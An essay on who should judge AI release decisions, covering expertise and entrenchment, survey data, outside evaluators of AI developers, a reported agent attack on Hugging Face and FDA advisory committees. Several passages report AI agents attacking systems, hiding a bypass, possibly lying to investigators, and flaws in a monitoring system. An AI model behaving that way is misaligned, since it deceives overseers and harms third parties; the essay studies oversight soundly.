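If a company gives experts more weight, somebody has to decide who the experts are. That person can keep a group in charge long after its members have stopped being the best judges. Political theorists call this entrenchment, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. It is a risk even though technical staff have little protection, as OpenAI's three dismissals show, whatever the reason for them.

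### People in charge decide who counts as an expert

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) proposes that citizens should have to pass an exam before they can vote. He concedes that a party in power might use the exam to exclude its opponents' supporters. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, thinks this danger is serious enough to rule the idea out. A party that won one narrow election could choose a qualification that its supporters tend to have. The smaller electorate would probably re-elect the party, which could then adjust the exam again. One precedent is the literacy tests that states in the American South used to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965.

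A company could do something similar without an exam, because a definition of expertise can sound reasonable and still favour the people who chose it. The chief executive in the invented case might define expertise as experience launching products, which would include the three executives and leave out the engineer. The engineer's team might count only people who have run the tests, which would leave out the emergency planner who knows what happens when a hospital's computers fail.

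The British government made this kind of choice in 2023, when it set up a taskforce on the risks of advanced AI. It planned an advisory board of experts in AI research and national security, and appealed for more technical experts to join. In their Edinburgh Futures Institute essay, Vallor and Luger objected that safety also requires people who understand psychology, law and ethics. They are probably right, but they direct a research programme of this broader kind, so their view would give people like them more say.

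The best safeguard is to publish the criteria for expertise before a dispute arises, with separate criteria for each kind of question. This doesn't prevent a narrow definition, since the British government was open about its own. But it lets people object early and makes it harder for a chief executive to change the definition after hearing an unwelcome warning.

### Experts choose successors who resemble them

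Suppose a company has a safety panel of nine people, five of whom think that catastrophic risks are exaggerated. The panel fills each vacancy by majority vote, and the majority appoints people who agree with it because it sincerely thinks they have better judgment. Once the other four members have left, the panel will be unanimous. People who make the same mistakes add little to each other's evidence, but an outsider might still find the agreement of nine experts very reassuring.

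Bagg's main example comes from national politics. Where leaders are chosen for "merit" instead of elected, they can promote supporters and remove rivals, because political merit is so vague. He cites evidence that Xi Jinping used an anti-corruption campaign this way before China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018.

Science is a fairer comparison for an AI company. Scientists also choose their successors, yet science has made enormous progress. Bagg thinks this is because scientists mostly agree on what good work is, settle disputes in open competition and have many independent centres of research. Few of their findings affect who holds power, so outsiders have little reason to take over their institutions. Even so, science has a long history of bias and exclusion.

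AI safety has fewer of these advantages. Industry staff and safety researchers disagree about basic questions, companies keep much of their evidence secret, and a handful of developers control the most capable models. A finding that a model is unsafe can also cost its developer a lot of money. A safety panel that chose its own members would therefore probably become entrenched more easily than a university physics department.

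Fixed terms would help, especially if different groups appointed the members. The board could choose three of the panel's nine members, the staff three and an outside body three, each for a single three-year term. The panel would lose some members just as they became good at the job, which matters in a field with so few specialists. But former members could still give evidence, so the panel could draw on their knowledge after they stopped voting.

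### Staff own shares in the company they judge

Suppose the engineer holds shares worth $1 million. If delaying the agent would cut the share price by 5%, a delay would cost her $50,000. If releasing it carries a 6% chance of a serious failure that would halve the price, a release would cost her $30,000 on average. She is therefore $20,000 better off on average if the company takes the risk. This calculation doesn't include harm to patients.

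An employee's shares in her company are a reason to discount her reassurances, but they make her warnings more credible, because she loses money by giving them. It isn't clear how much shares influence people. The OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return might have done so even without a share sale at stake, and no study appears to have compared the safety judgments of employees who hold shares with those of colleagues who don't.

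Staff could disclose how much equity they hold and when they can sell it. But disclosure works best when interests differ, and at an AI developer nearly everyone on a panel might report a large holding. For the few people with power over a release, cash pay would be safer than equity. Anthropic similarly proposes that its outside evaluators own none of its equity.

### Only insiders have seen the evidence

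An outside evaluator can't build a record of judging unreleased models unless a developer lets him see them. After a year, an engineer at the company might have predicted the results of 100 tests, and the evaluator only two. If the company weights people's concerns by their track records, it will give the evaluator's little weight because he has had so few chances to make predictions. It may then see no reason to invite him again.

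There are good reasons for much of this secrecy, and many researchers accept some of it. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of machine-learning researchers thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. An outsider needs access to the model, not just a description of the methods, to test for dangerous behaviour. However, the question was about open publication, and a researcher who opposes publishing a model might still let an evaluator test it in private.

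The company could give some outsiders the same access as its staff and ask everyone the same test questions. An outside body would mark the answers, so that nobody at the company could favour colleagues. That body could publish old questions and scores once they were no longer sensitive.

### People learn to game the score

Brennan thinks companies might sell prep courses if voters had to pass an exam, as they do for American college entrance exams. He doesn't consider this much of a problem, and studying economics for an exam could make someone a better voter. But a person might learn how to score well on a company's safety record without becoming a better judge of danger.

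A badly designed score could even reward engineers for staying silent. If 2% of agents would cause a serious failure, an engineer who never warns about anything is right 98% of the time. One who warns about 80% of the dangerous agents and 10% of the safe ones is right only about 90% of the time. From those percentages, the log-odds rule gives the silent engineer a weight of 3.9 and the one who warns a weight of 2.2. Counting missed dangers and false alarms separately would prevent this by giving the silent engineer no weight.

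People can also influence the results they are predicting. Suppose the engineer had predicted that her agent would hide a bypass in fewer than 10 of its 400 runs. She would be right if she counted only the 8 plain cases and wrong if she also counted the 20 vague reports. Somebody who doesn't know her prediction should therefore classify the runs. The company should also regularly retest people with new questions, because a high score from three generations of models ago may show only that the person understood those models.

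### How AI experts differ from the public

These safeguards matter more if experts see AI differently from everyone else. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts in the United States.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
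| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Very worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
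| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but they distrusted AI companies almost as much. Most people in both groups worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. So someone could expect great benefits from AI and still want stricter rules for its developers.

Pew drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered business, policy or ethics. Many had probably never trained a large model. Pew had no reliable figures on AI experts as a whole, so it couldn't adjust its sample to match that population. The results therefore describe only the people who replied.

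Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. In the general public, the figures were 22% and 12%. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that male researchers tended to rate problems such as surveillance and biased hiring as less important than other researchers did.

However, the gap between experts and the public isn't mainly due to the high share of men among the experts. Judging from Pew's percentages, about three quarters of its experts were men. If half had been men, about 50% of the experts would have been positive instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Women among the experts were three times as likely to be positive as women in general.

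### Knowledge, selection or interest?

Experts may be more hopeful because they know more. They were more pessimistic than the public about some things, such as jobs for truck drivers, which 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected to decline. We wouldn't expect that if experts simply liked AI. It suggests they were thinking about what the technology can do, though nobody will know for years whether they were right.

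Selection is another explanation, because people who find AI exciting are more likely to make a career of it. A survey of priests would find more belief in God than a survey of the public, but few atheists would change their minds because of that result.

The third explanation is that experts and the public have different stakes in AI. Someone with scarce AI skills can expect to benefit from AI, while a cashier may lose her job to it. 76% of experts and 24% of the public say AI will benefit them personally, and both groups may be right about themselves. But an expert who generalises from her own prospects could easily underestimate how much other people have to lose.

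Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the company staff weren't just more trusting in general. Company staff may know more about how carefully companies behave, may have joined because they already trusted companies, or may prefer to think well of their employers. Researchers could ask the same people before and after they change jobs. If their confidence rises after they join a company, the trust they already had can't be the whole explanation.

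Experts also differ from the public on questions unrelated to how models work. Zhang and colleagues asked people how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the US trusted the American military less than the American public did (0.73 against 1.56) and the United Nations more (1.74 against 1.06). A company that gave these researchers more power because they understand machine learning would also give more weight to their views on the military and the United Nations.

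### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", and Brennan defends a moderate form of it. He argues that if jurors paid no attention to a trial and then convicted the defendant, the defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict, even if it happened to be correct, because the jurors gambled with his freedom. Brennan concludes that when people impose a high-stakes decision on others by force, they must be competent and must decide competently. Voters impose governments on each other, so he thinks the same rule should apply to them.

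David Estlund, another philosopher, replies that being right doesn't put anyone in charge. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". In a debate with an economist published by Cato Unbound (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule us just by deciding whether Catholicism was true. Estlund thinks experts may rule only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept their claim to expertise, including reasonable people who are mistaken.

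Brennan answers that he only wants to stop incompetent people from being bosses, not to make experts the bosses. This weaker claim is easier to defend.

Estlund's second argument, in *Why Not Epistocracy*, is about hidden bias. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people to govern well, but argues that the people who get it may differ from everyone else in ways that cancel the benefit. If the educated are mostly rich, white or male, the state could give the extra votes to a more representative sample of them. But that sample might still be more prejudiced than the public in some way that nobody can measure, or that nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that a reasonable person could suspect this, and that the suspicion is enough to defeat the claim to extra power, though he doesn't claim that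 the prejudice exists.

Testing people for competence may not remove the problem. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group. Suppose, for example, that an AI company has 40 testers, half of whom trained in one team, and that 80% of that half pass the company's exam, compared with 40% of the others. Then 16 of the 24 who pass come from that team. They may all be good testers, but two thirds of the qualified judges will overlook anything that team's training taught them to overlook.

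For the sake of argument, Brennan accepts that his exam would be unjust for the reasons Estlund gives. But he thinks it would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which excludes some very well-informed 17-year-olds, and less unjust than letting incompetent people decide. The comparison with age is weaker than he suggests, because a government can write questions that its opponents' supporters are likely to get wrong but can't easily change their ages. Brennan takes this risk seriously and suggests trying the exam in a single state first.

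Estlund's argument has the opposite weakness, because one can suspect almost any group of a bias that nobody has found. He accepts some of this. Victims of injustice may understand justice better, but he rejects giving them more say on that basis because their suffering may also have distorted their judgment. If his argument works against the engineer, it also works against giving the patients extra votes because they know best what it is like to depend on a hospital. He also does not claim that everyone should have equal power, and does not object to the extra power of legislators and judges, for example.

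### From states to companies

Citizens normally start with one vote each, but a company's chief executive can overrule almost everybody. If asked what made him boss, he would usually say that the board appointed him under rules the law recognises, not that he is the wisest person there. The engineer can't give that answer just because she is right about the agent, but she could if the board gave her the power to delay releases. Estlund's question is therefore a good objection to staff who seize control on the grounds that they know best, but a poor objection to a company that chooses to give an expert some authority.

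Brennan's principle doesn't strictly apply to the agent either, because the company can't force hospitals to buy it. But a patient who arrives in an ambulance can't realistically choose the hospital's software, so the reasoning behind the principle still seems to apply. The executives read a summary of the engineer's findings, which makes them a little like jurors who missed most of the trial, so that reasoning would count against them before it counted in her favour.

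In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy (2021) considers four differences between companies and states: companies can't use physical force, employees can leave, managers control less of people's lives, and the state can overrule companies. He thinks none of these excuses managers from answering to the people they command. A town's mayor is also subject to national law, for example, but that doesn't make local elections pointless.

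This gives the engineer and the receptionist the same claim to some say in how the company treats them, because both take orders, regardless of expertise. It gives the patients no claim, because they don't work for the company, even though they bear the risk.

González-Ricoy also discusses the worry that giving employees power makes companies less efficient. Several European countries require some companies to have employee representatives on their boards. He cites recent studies that found this did no economic harm and may even have increased investment and output per worker. These studies weaken the argument that sharing power with staff must be expensive, though they weren't about safety.

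### Staff power compared with executive power

Technical staff at AI developers are far from entrenched. They can't normally choose their successors or decide who counts as an expert. Their main power is to leave or complain in public. When Zhang and colleagues asked what researchers would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The case was hypothetical, and fewer might give up a well-paid job in practice.

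Executives, though, can already use all five routes. They choose the advisers, as OpenAI's appointment rules show, and decide what outsiders may see. They also choose how to measure their employees' performance, and often own more shares than the engineers do. So the company has to ask whether decisions would be better if biased engineers could check biased executives, not just whether the engineers would be biased.

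Suppose the executives would release half of all dangerous agents, and an engineer with the power to delay a release would miss 20% of all dangerous agents. If their mistakes are independent, 10% of dangerous agents are released. If the engineer misses only agents that the executives would also have missed, 20% are released, which is still much better than the 50% released without her. However, she would also delay some safe agents.

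Some powers also carry much less risk of entrenchment than others. The power to appoint the safety panel or write its entry criteria would let an engineer decide who has her job next year. Rights to a written answer, an appeal to the board or a two-week delay would not, so a company can give its technical staff plenty of these rights and leave appointments to several different groups.

When a company asks a regulator to trust its experts, its engineers and executives are on the same side, because they work for the same company and often own shares in it. If the regulator accepted that only people who had worked on the most advanced models could judge them, almost everyone counted as qualified to contradict the company would work for it or a rival.

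## What outside experts add and what they need

A regulator can also hear from people who work for neither the developer nor a rival, if the developer lets them study its models. They lose nothing when a release is delayed, and they haven't spent a year building the product. But they can judge only what they see, and the developer usually controls that. It may also demand secrecy in return for access, pay them, or leave them hoping to be invited back.

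Independence and access affect how much an outsider's opinion is worth. In the invented case, the evaluator's favourable report lowered the chief executive's estimate from 14% to about 6%, assuming that evaluators like him wrongly clear 36% of dangerous agents. If the evaluator could read the engineer's test runs and question her, he might clear only 10% of dangerous agents, and the same report would lower the estimate to below 2%. If he had seen very little and wanted the company's next contract, he might clear 60% of them, and the estimate would stay near 10%.

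Approval from outside experts who have seen little of a model shouldn't reassure anybody, so a developer with a safe model has a selfish reason to let them see more. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason to limit what they see.

### Four kinds of outsider

Outside evaluators test a model, or review evidence about it, and report their findings. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates to outside evaluators, including METR and the British and American AI safety institutes. OpenAI says it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

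An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. People often confuse the words "evaluator" and "auditor". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations, all done under secrecy agreements.

An advisory panel usually bases its recommendation on papers and presentations that others have prepared, while an embedded evaluator works inside the developer and has continuing access to its staff and systems.

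| | Access | Independence | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The model and whatever else the developer shares | Often depends on the developer for future access | Reports a finding |
| Auditor | Records and systems needed to check a claim | Should have no stake, but the client often pays | Gives an opinion, which a law or contract may require |
| Advisory panel | Mostly prepared papers | Members have other jobs, but the decision-maker often appoints them | Recommends or votes |
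| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff, over months | Has another employer, but works beside the people it judges | Reports a finding |

In practice, evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR says outsiders need to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour to investigate an AI incident thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR published its proposal on 28 July 2026. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

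*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated seven questions about an 18-day period that OpenAI chose. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Six of the questions resembled ones on METR's own list, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

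The agreement left out whether this behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A board would particularly want an outsider's opinion on the safeguards, investigation and fixes, because those are where the company's staff have the most reason to judge their own work leniently.

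The three researchers read, or used software to read, about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

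OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that behaved differently. It then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a broader set. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good technique for outsiders who must rely on records the company selected, although here OpenAI also supplied the message board.

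Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught the agents making mistakes, suspected them of being too charitable, and couldn't rule out that they had lied. Investigators wouldn't normally rely on a suspect to summarise the evidence, but the alternative was to leave nearly all of it unread.

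The researchers could freely describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, but the researchers could tell readers whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They report one such gap, about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The researchers also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't tell how much those changes softened it.

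The effect of the outside researchers' findings is hard to identify. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI announced its pause in training before the researchers published their report on 26 August, so the published report didn't cause the pause, though conversations during their visits might have contributed to it. The researchers had no power to delay anything, and OpenAI hadn't intended to release the main model anyway.

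METR took no payment for the work, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. METR's *Featured Research* says companies usually provide it with access and credits but no fee. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so the credits were worth little by comparison. METR can therefore offend a developer without much financial risk, but it can't examine a model if the developer withdraws access.

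### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it only wanted confidential information removed and wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

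The companies fear that an evaluator will carry their secrets to a rival. One proposal was to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it could keep evaluators from noticing that one company had solved a problem another was ignoring. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

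Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. METR's team has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

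Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. If a company removes an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret, its evaluator may therefore dispute the redaction in public.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. It may know more about pathogens than METR does, but Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. A trial period is reasonable when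 access involves secrets, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company.

The announced terms don't appear to let METR delay a release. Its written reviews can also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It does evaluate some models before release, but its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, so the public had no time to respond before the launch.

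An evaluator can still influence what a company writes about its risks. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and issued two versions of the review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. An appendix describes the differences between the versions, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed.

### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but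 the researchers hadn't checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. This arrangement is worse than the one for the Hugging Face investigation, because readers can't tell a complete summary from a censored one unless evaluators can say that something important is missing. METR and Redwood agreed to these terms for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future.

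On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as promising them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length and shows that they differ a good deal between the four.

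METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in its favour, but it is odd for an assessor to work for a company that might buy it.

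| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Six days, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Full report; OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could flag important gaps |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks, with an escort | Broad summary; no independent right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's risk staff, with three exclusions | METR's own findings; it can challenge redactions publicly |
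| SecureBio at Anthropic | One narrow subject | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, with approved staff contacts | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, selected models and tests | No results about internal-only models |

Nothing announced about any of these arrangements lets the outsiders delay a release.

The November terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised evaluators. A researcher quoted by Boise State Public Radio says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which employees the team talks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer,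 but its report is based largely on announcements by the assessors and OpenAI.

Suppose the engineer in the invented case worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell Apollo about her 28 worrying runs. If she weren't on the list of approved contacts, Apollo would have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But she would lose her confidentiality before she had said anything, and after the dismissals in October she might keep quiet.

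If the engineer did talk, Apollo couldn't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken, and a rumour shouldn't be reported as a finding. As a safeguard, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The engineer would help most by telling Apollo which test runs to ask for, because then nobody would have to rely on her word.

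thezvi's main complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its commitments. The closest is a second Transluce project, intended for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Evaluators may have good reasons not to want power over releases. An evaluator who has approved a model has a reputation to protect, and so may be slower to notice evidence that the model is doing harm. A developer can also withdraw a power it granted by contract, most easily just after an evaluator has used it. But if evaluators only report, somebody who can act on their findings must receive them in full before the release. OpenAI's board could ask the assessors to brief it directly, which wouldn't require publishing any secrets.

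### What the law requires

In the United States, outside evaluation of advanced models depends mostly on companies' promises. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its four agreements support that commitment. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that chose a friendly auditor or ended an agreement early would face criticism but no penalty.

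California came close to requiring audits with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Its successor, SB 53, instead requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Another California bill, AB 1405 from 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report their misconduct. This would help companies and the public identify bad auditors, but it wouldn't give good ones access to developers. Illinois legislators have also considered outside audits, in SB 315.

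The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluations of the models that pose the greatest risks, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. It also calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't define the term. A developer could therefore describe either six days with an escort or six months with a desk as appropriate.

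The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and if they find a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine developers that refuse. The experts can only report their findings, but the Commission can act on them and has no product to sell. Of these arrangements, this one gives outsiders the clearest route to stopping a model, though it is better suited to withdrawing a model from the market than to delaying its launch.

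### When the FDA asks outsiders to vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. For decades, it has been able to consult advisory committees of outside experts, mostly doctors and academics, on difficult decisions. Anyone can nominate a member, but the FDA chooses. It checks candidates' financial interests and can waive a conflict if it needs someone's knowledge. A committee may include a consumer representative, who usually has a vote, and an industry representative, who doesn't.

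The members read the company's data and the agency's analysis, question both sides in public, and vote. Since 2007 they have voted simultaneously and then explained their votes aloud. Before that they voted in turn, so a hesitant member could follow those who had already spoken. Simultaneous voting keeps their errors a little more independent, without any drawback.

The votes don't bind the FDA. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) studied committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from 22% of them. In three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee, so it was more lenient than its outside experts advised in only about 1 case in 18.

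The FDA looks more lenient in a later study of votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021 (Daval and colleagues, 2023). It approved 97% of the drugs that committees had supported but turned down only 67% of those they had opposed. A likely reason is that this study included approvals that came after an initial rejection, sometimes with better data. Both studies show that outsiders can have a lot of influence without a binding vote, although committees and the agency would often agree anyway because they see the same evidence.

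The FDA's best-known departure from an advisory committee's advice concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed to be failing. A later analysis found a benefit in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

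The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. Aducanumab clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It hadn't asked the committee to consider approval on that basis, and three members resigned.

The FDA may have been right about amyloid, since lecanemab, a related drug, later modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. But an organisation that chooses what to ask outside experts can avoid their answer by basing its decision on something else. If an AI developer asked experts whether its monitor caught enough of an agent's misbehaviour, and they said no, it could still release the agent on the grounds that few customers would give it dangerous permissions. A good rule would send the decision back to the experts whenever the grounds for it changed.

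The committee's vote still mattered because it was public, so anyone deciding whether to buy the drug could see the result and the members' reasons. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, made its own assessment and in 2022 restricted coverage of drugs like aducanumab mostly to patients in studies. Sales were tiny, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. A hospital choosing an AI agent would benefit from a similar record of experts' votes and reasons.

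The FDA's committees advise a regulator, and a company can't sell a drug until that regulator approves it. An AI developer can't copy this, the most important part of the system, because its panel would advise the company that sells the product.

### Designing a board of outsiders

A developer that still wants such a panel has many design choices to make. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), group them under five questions: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. Because no single design suits every company, they offer options and discuss how each affects the board's ability to reduce risk.

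The choice of members can end a board before it meets. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one of the eight members.

In 2022 the advisory board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a massacre at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine of the board's members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Advisers can therefore have some power even when a company ignores their vote, but they can use the power of resigning only once.

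Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta has committed to following the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board's broader policy recommendations are only advice. Meta also put the board's funding into a trust so that it can't cut the budget after a ruling it dislikes. An AI developer could let an outside board make binding rulings on a narrow question, such as whether a model has met a limit on concealment that the company set in advance, and treat the board's other recommendations as advice.

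A board could also have the power to delay a release for two weeks, and its voting rule would then matter a great deal. Suppose its five members make independent errors and each judges as well as the evaluator in the invented case, objecting to 64% of dangerous agents and 10% of safe ones. If any one member can impose a delay, the board will delay 99% of dangerous agents but also 41% of safe ones. If two must object, it will delay 94% of dangerous agents and only 8% of safe ones.

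Requiring two objections is clearly better on these figures, but the figures depend on the five members having different information. If all five read the same summary from the company and always reach the same conclusion, they will delay only 64% of dangerous agents, the same share as one member alone. The company would do better to give one member the engineer's transcripts, let another run new tests, and send a third to ask the hospitals what happens when their computers fail.

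## The case for public participation

A company's board member who asks hospital staff what happens when the computers fail is collecting evidence, but the patients still have no say in whether the company should take the risk. Supporters of public participation want to change that, and they give three main reasons: people who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it, ordinary people know things that experts miss, and public involvement makes decisions legitimate.

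These reasons support different ways of choosing whom to consult. If patients deserve a say because they bear the risk, the company should ask a representative sample of them. It should ask the nurse who ran a ward through the last computer failure if it wants useful knowledge, even if she is unrepresentative of the public.

### Who may accept a risk for other people?

A surgeon usually understands the risks of an operation far better than her patient does, but she still needs the patient's consent. Even if she knows that 2 patients in 100 die, she can't tell from that figure whether this patient should prefer a 2% risk of death to living with the pain.

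AI developers make similar choices for people they will never meet. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right, since a society that accepted no bad outcomes would have no cars, but Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

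The objection is strongest when the risks and benefits fall on different people. Suppose the agent in the invented case prevents five deaths a year by closing security flaws and causes two by shutting systems down. It saves a net three lives, but the two people who die may have been at a hospital that was already well protected and had little to gain from the agent. In their Edinburgh Futures Institute essay, Vallor and Luger ask who is at low risk from the systems that officials call "low risk".

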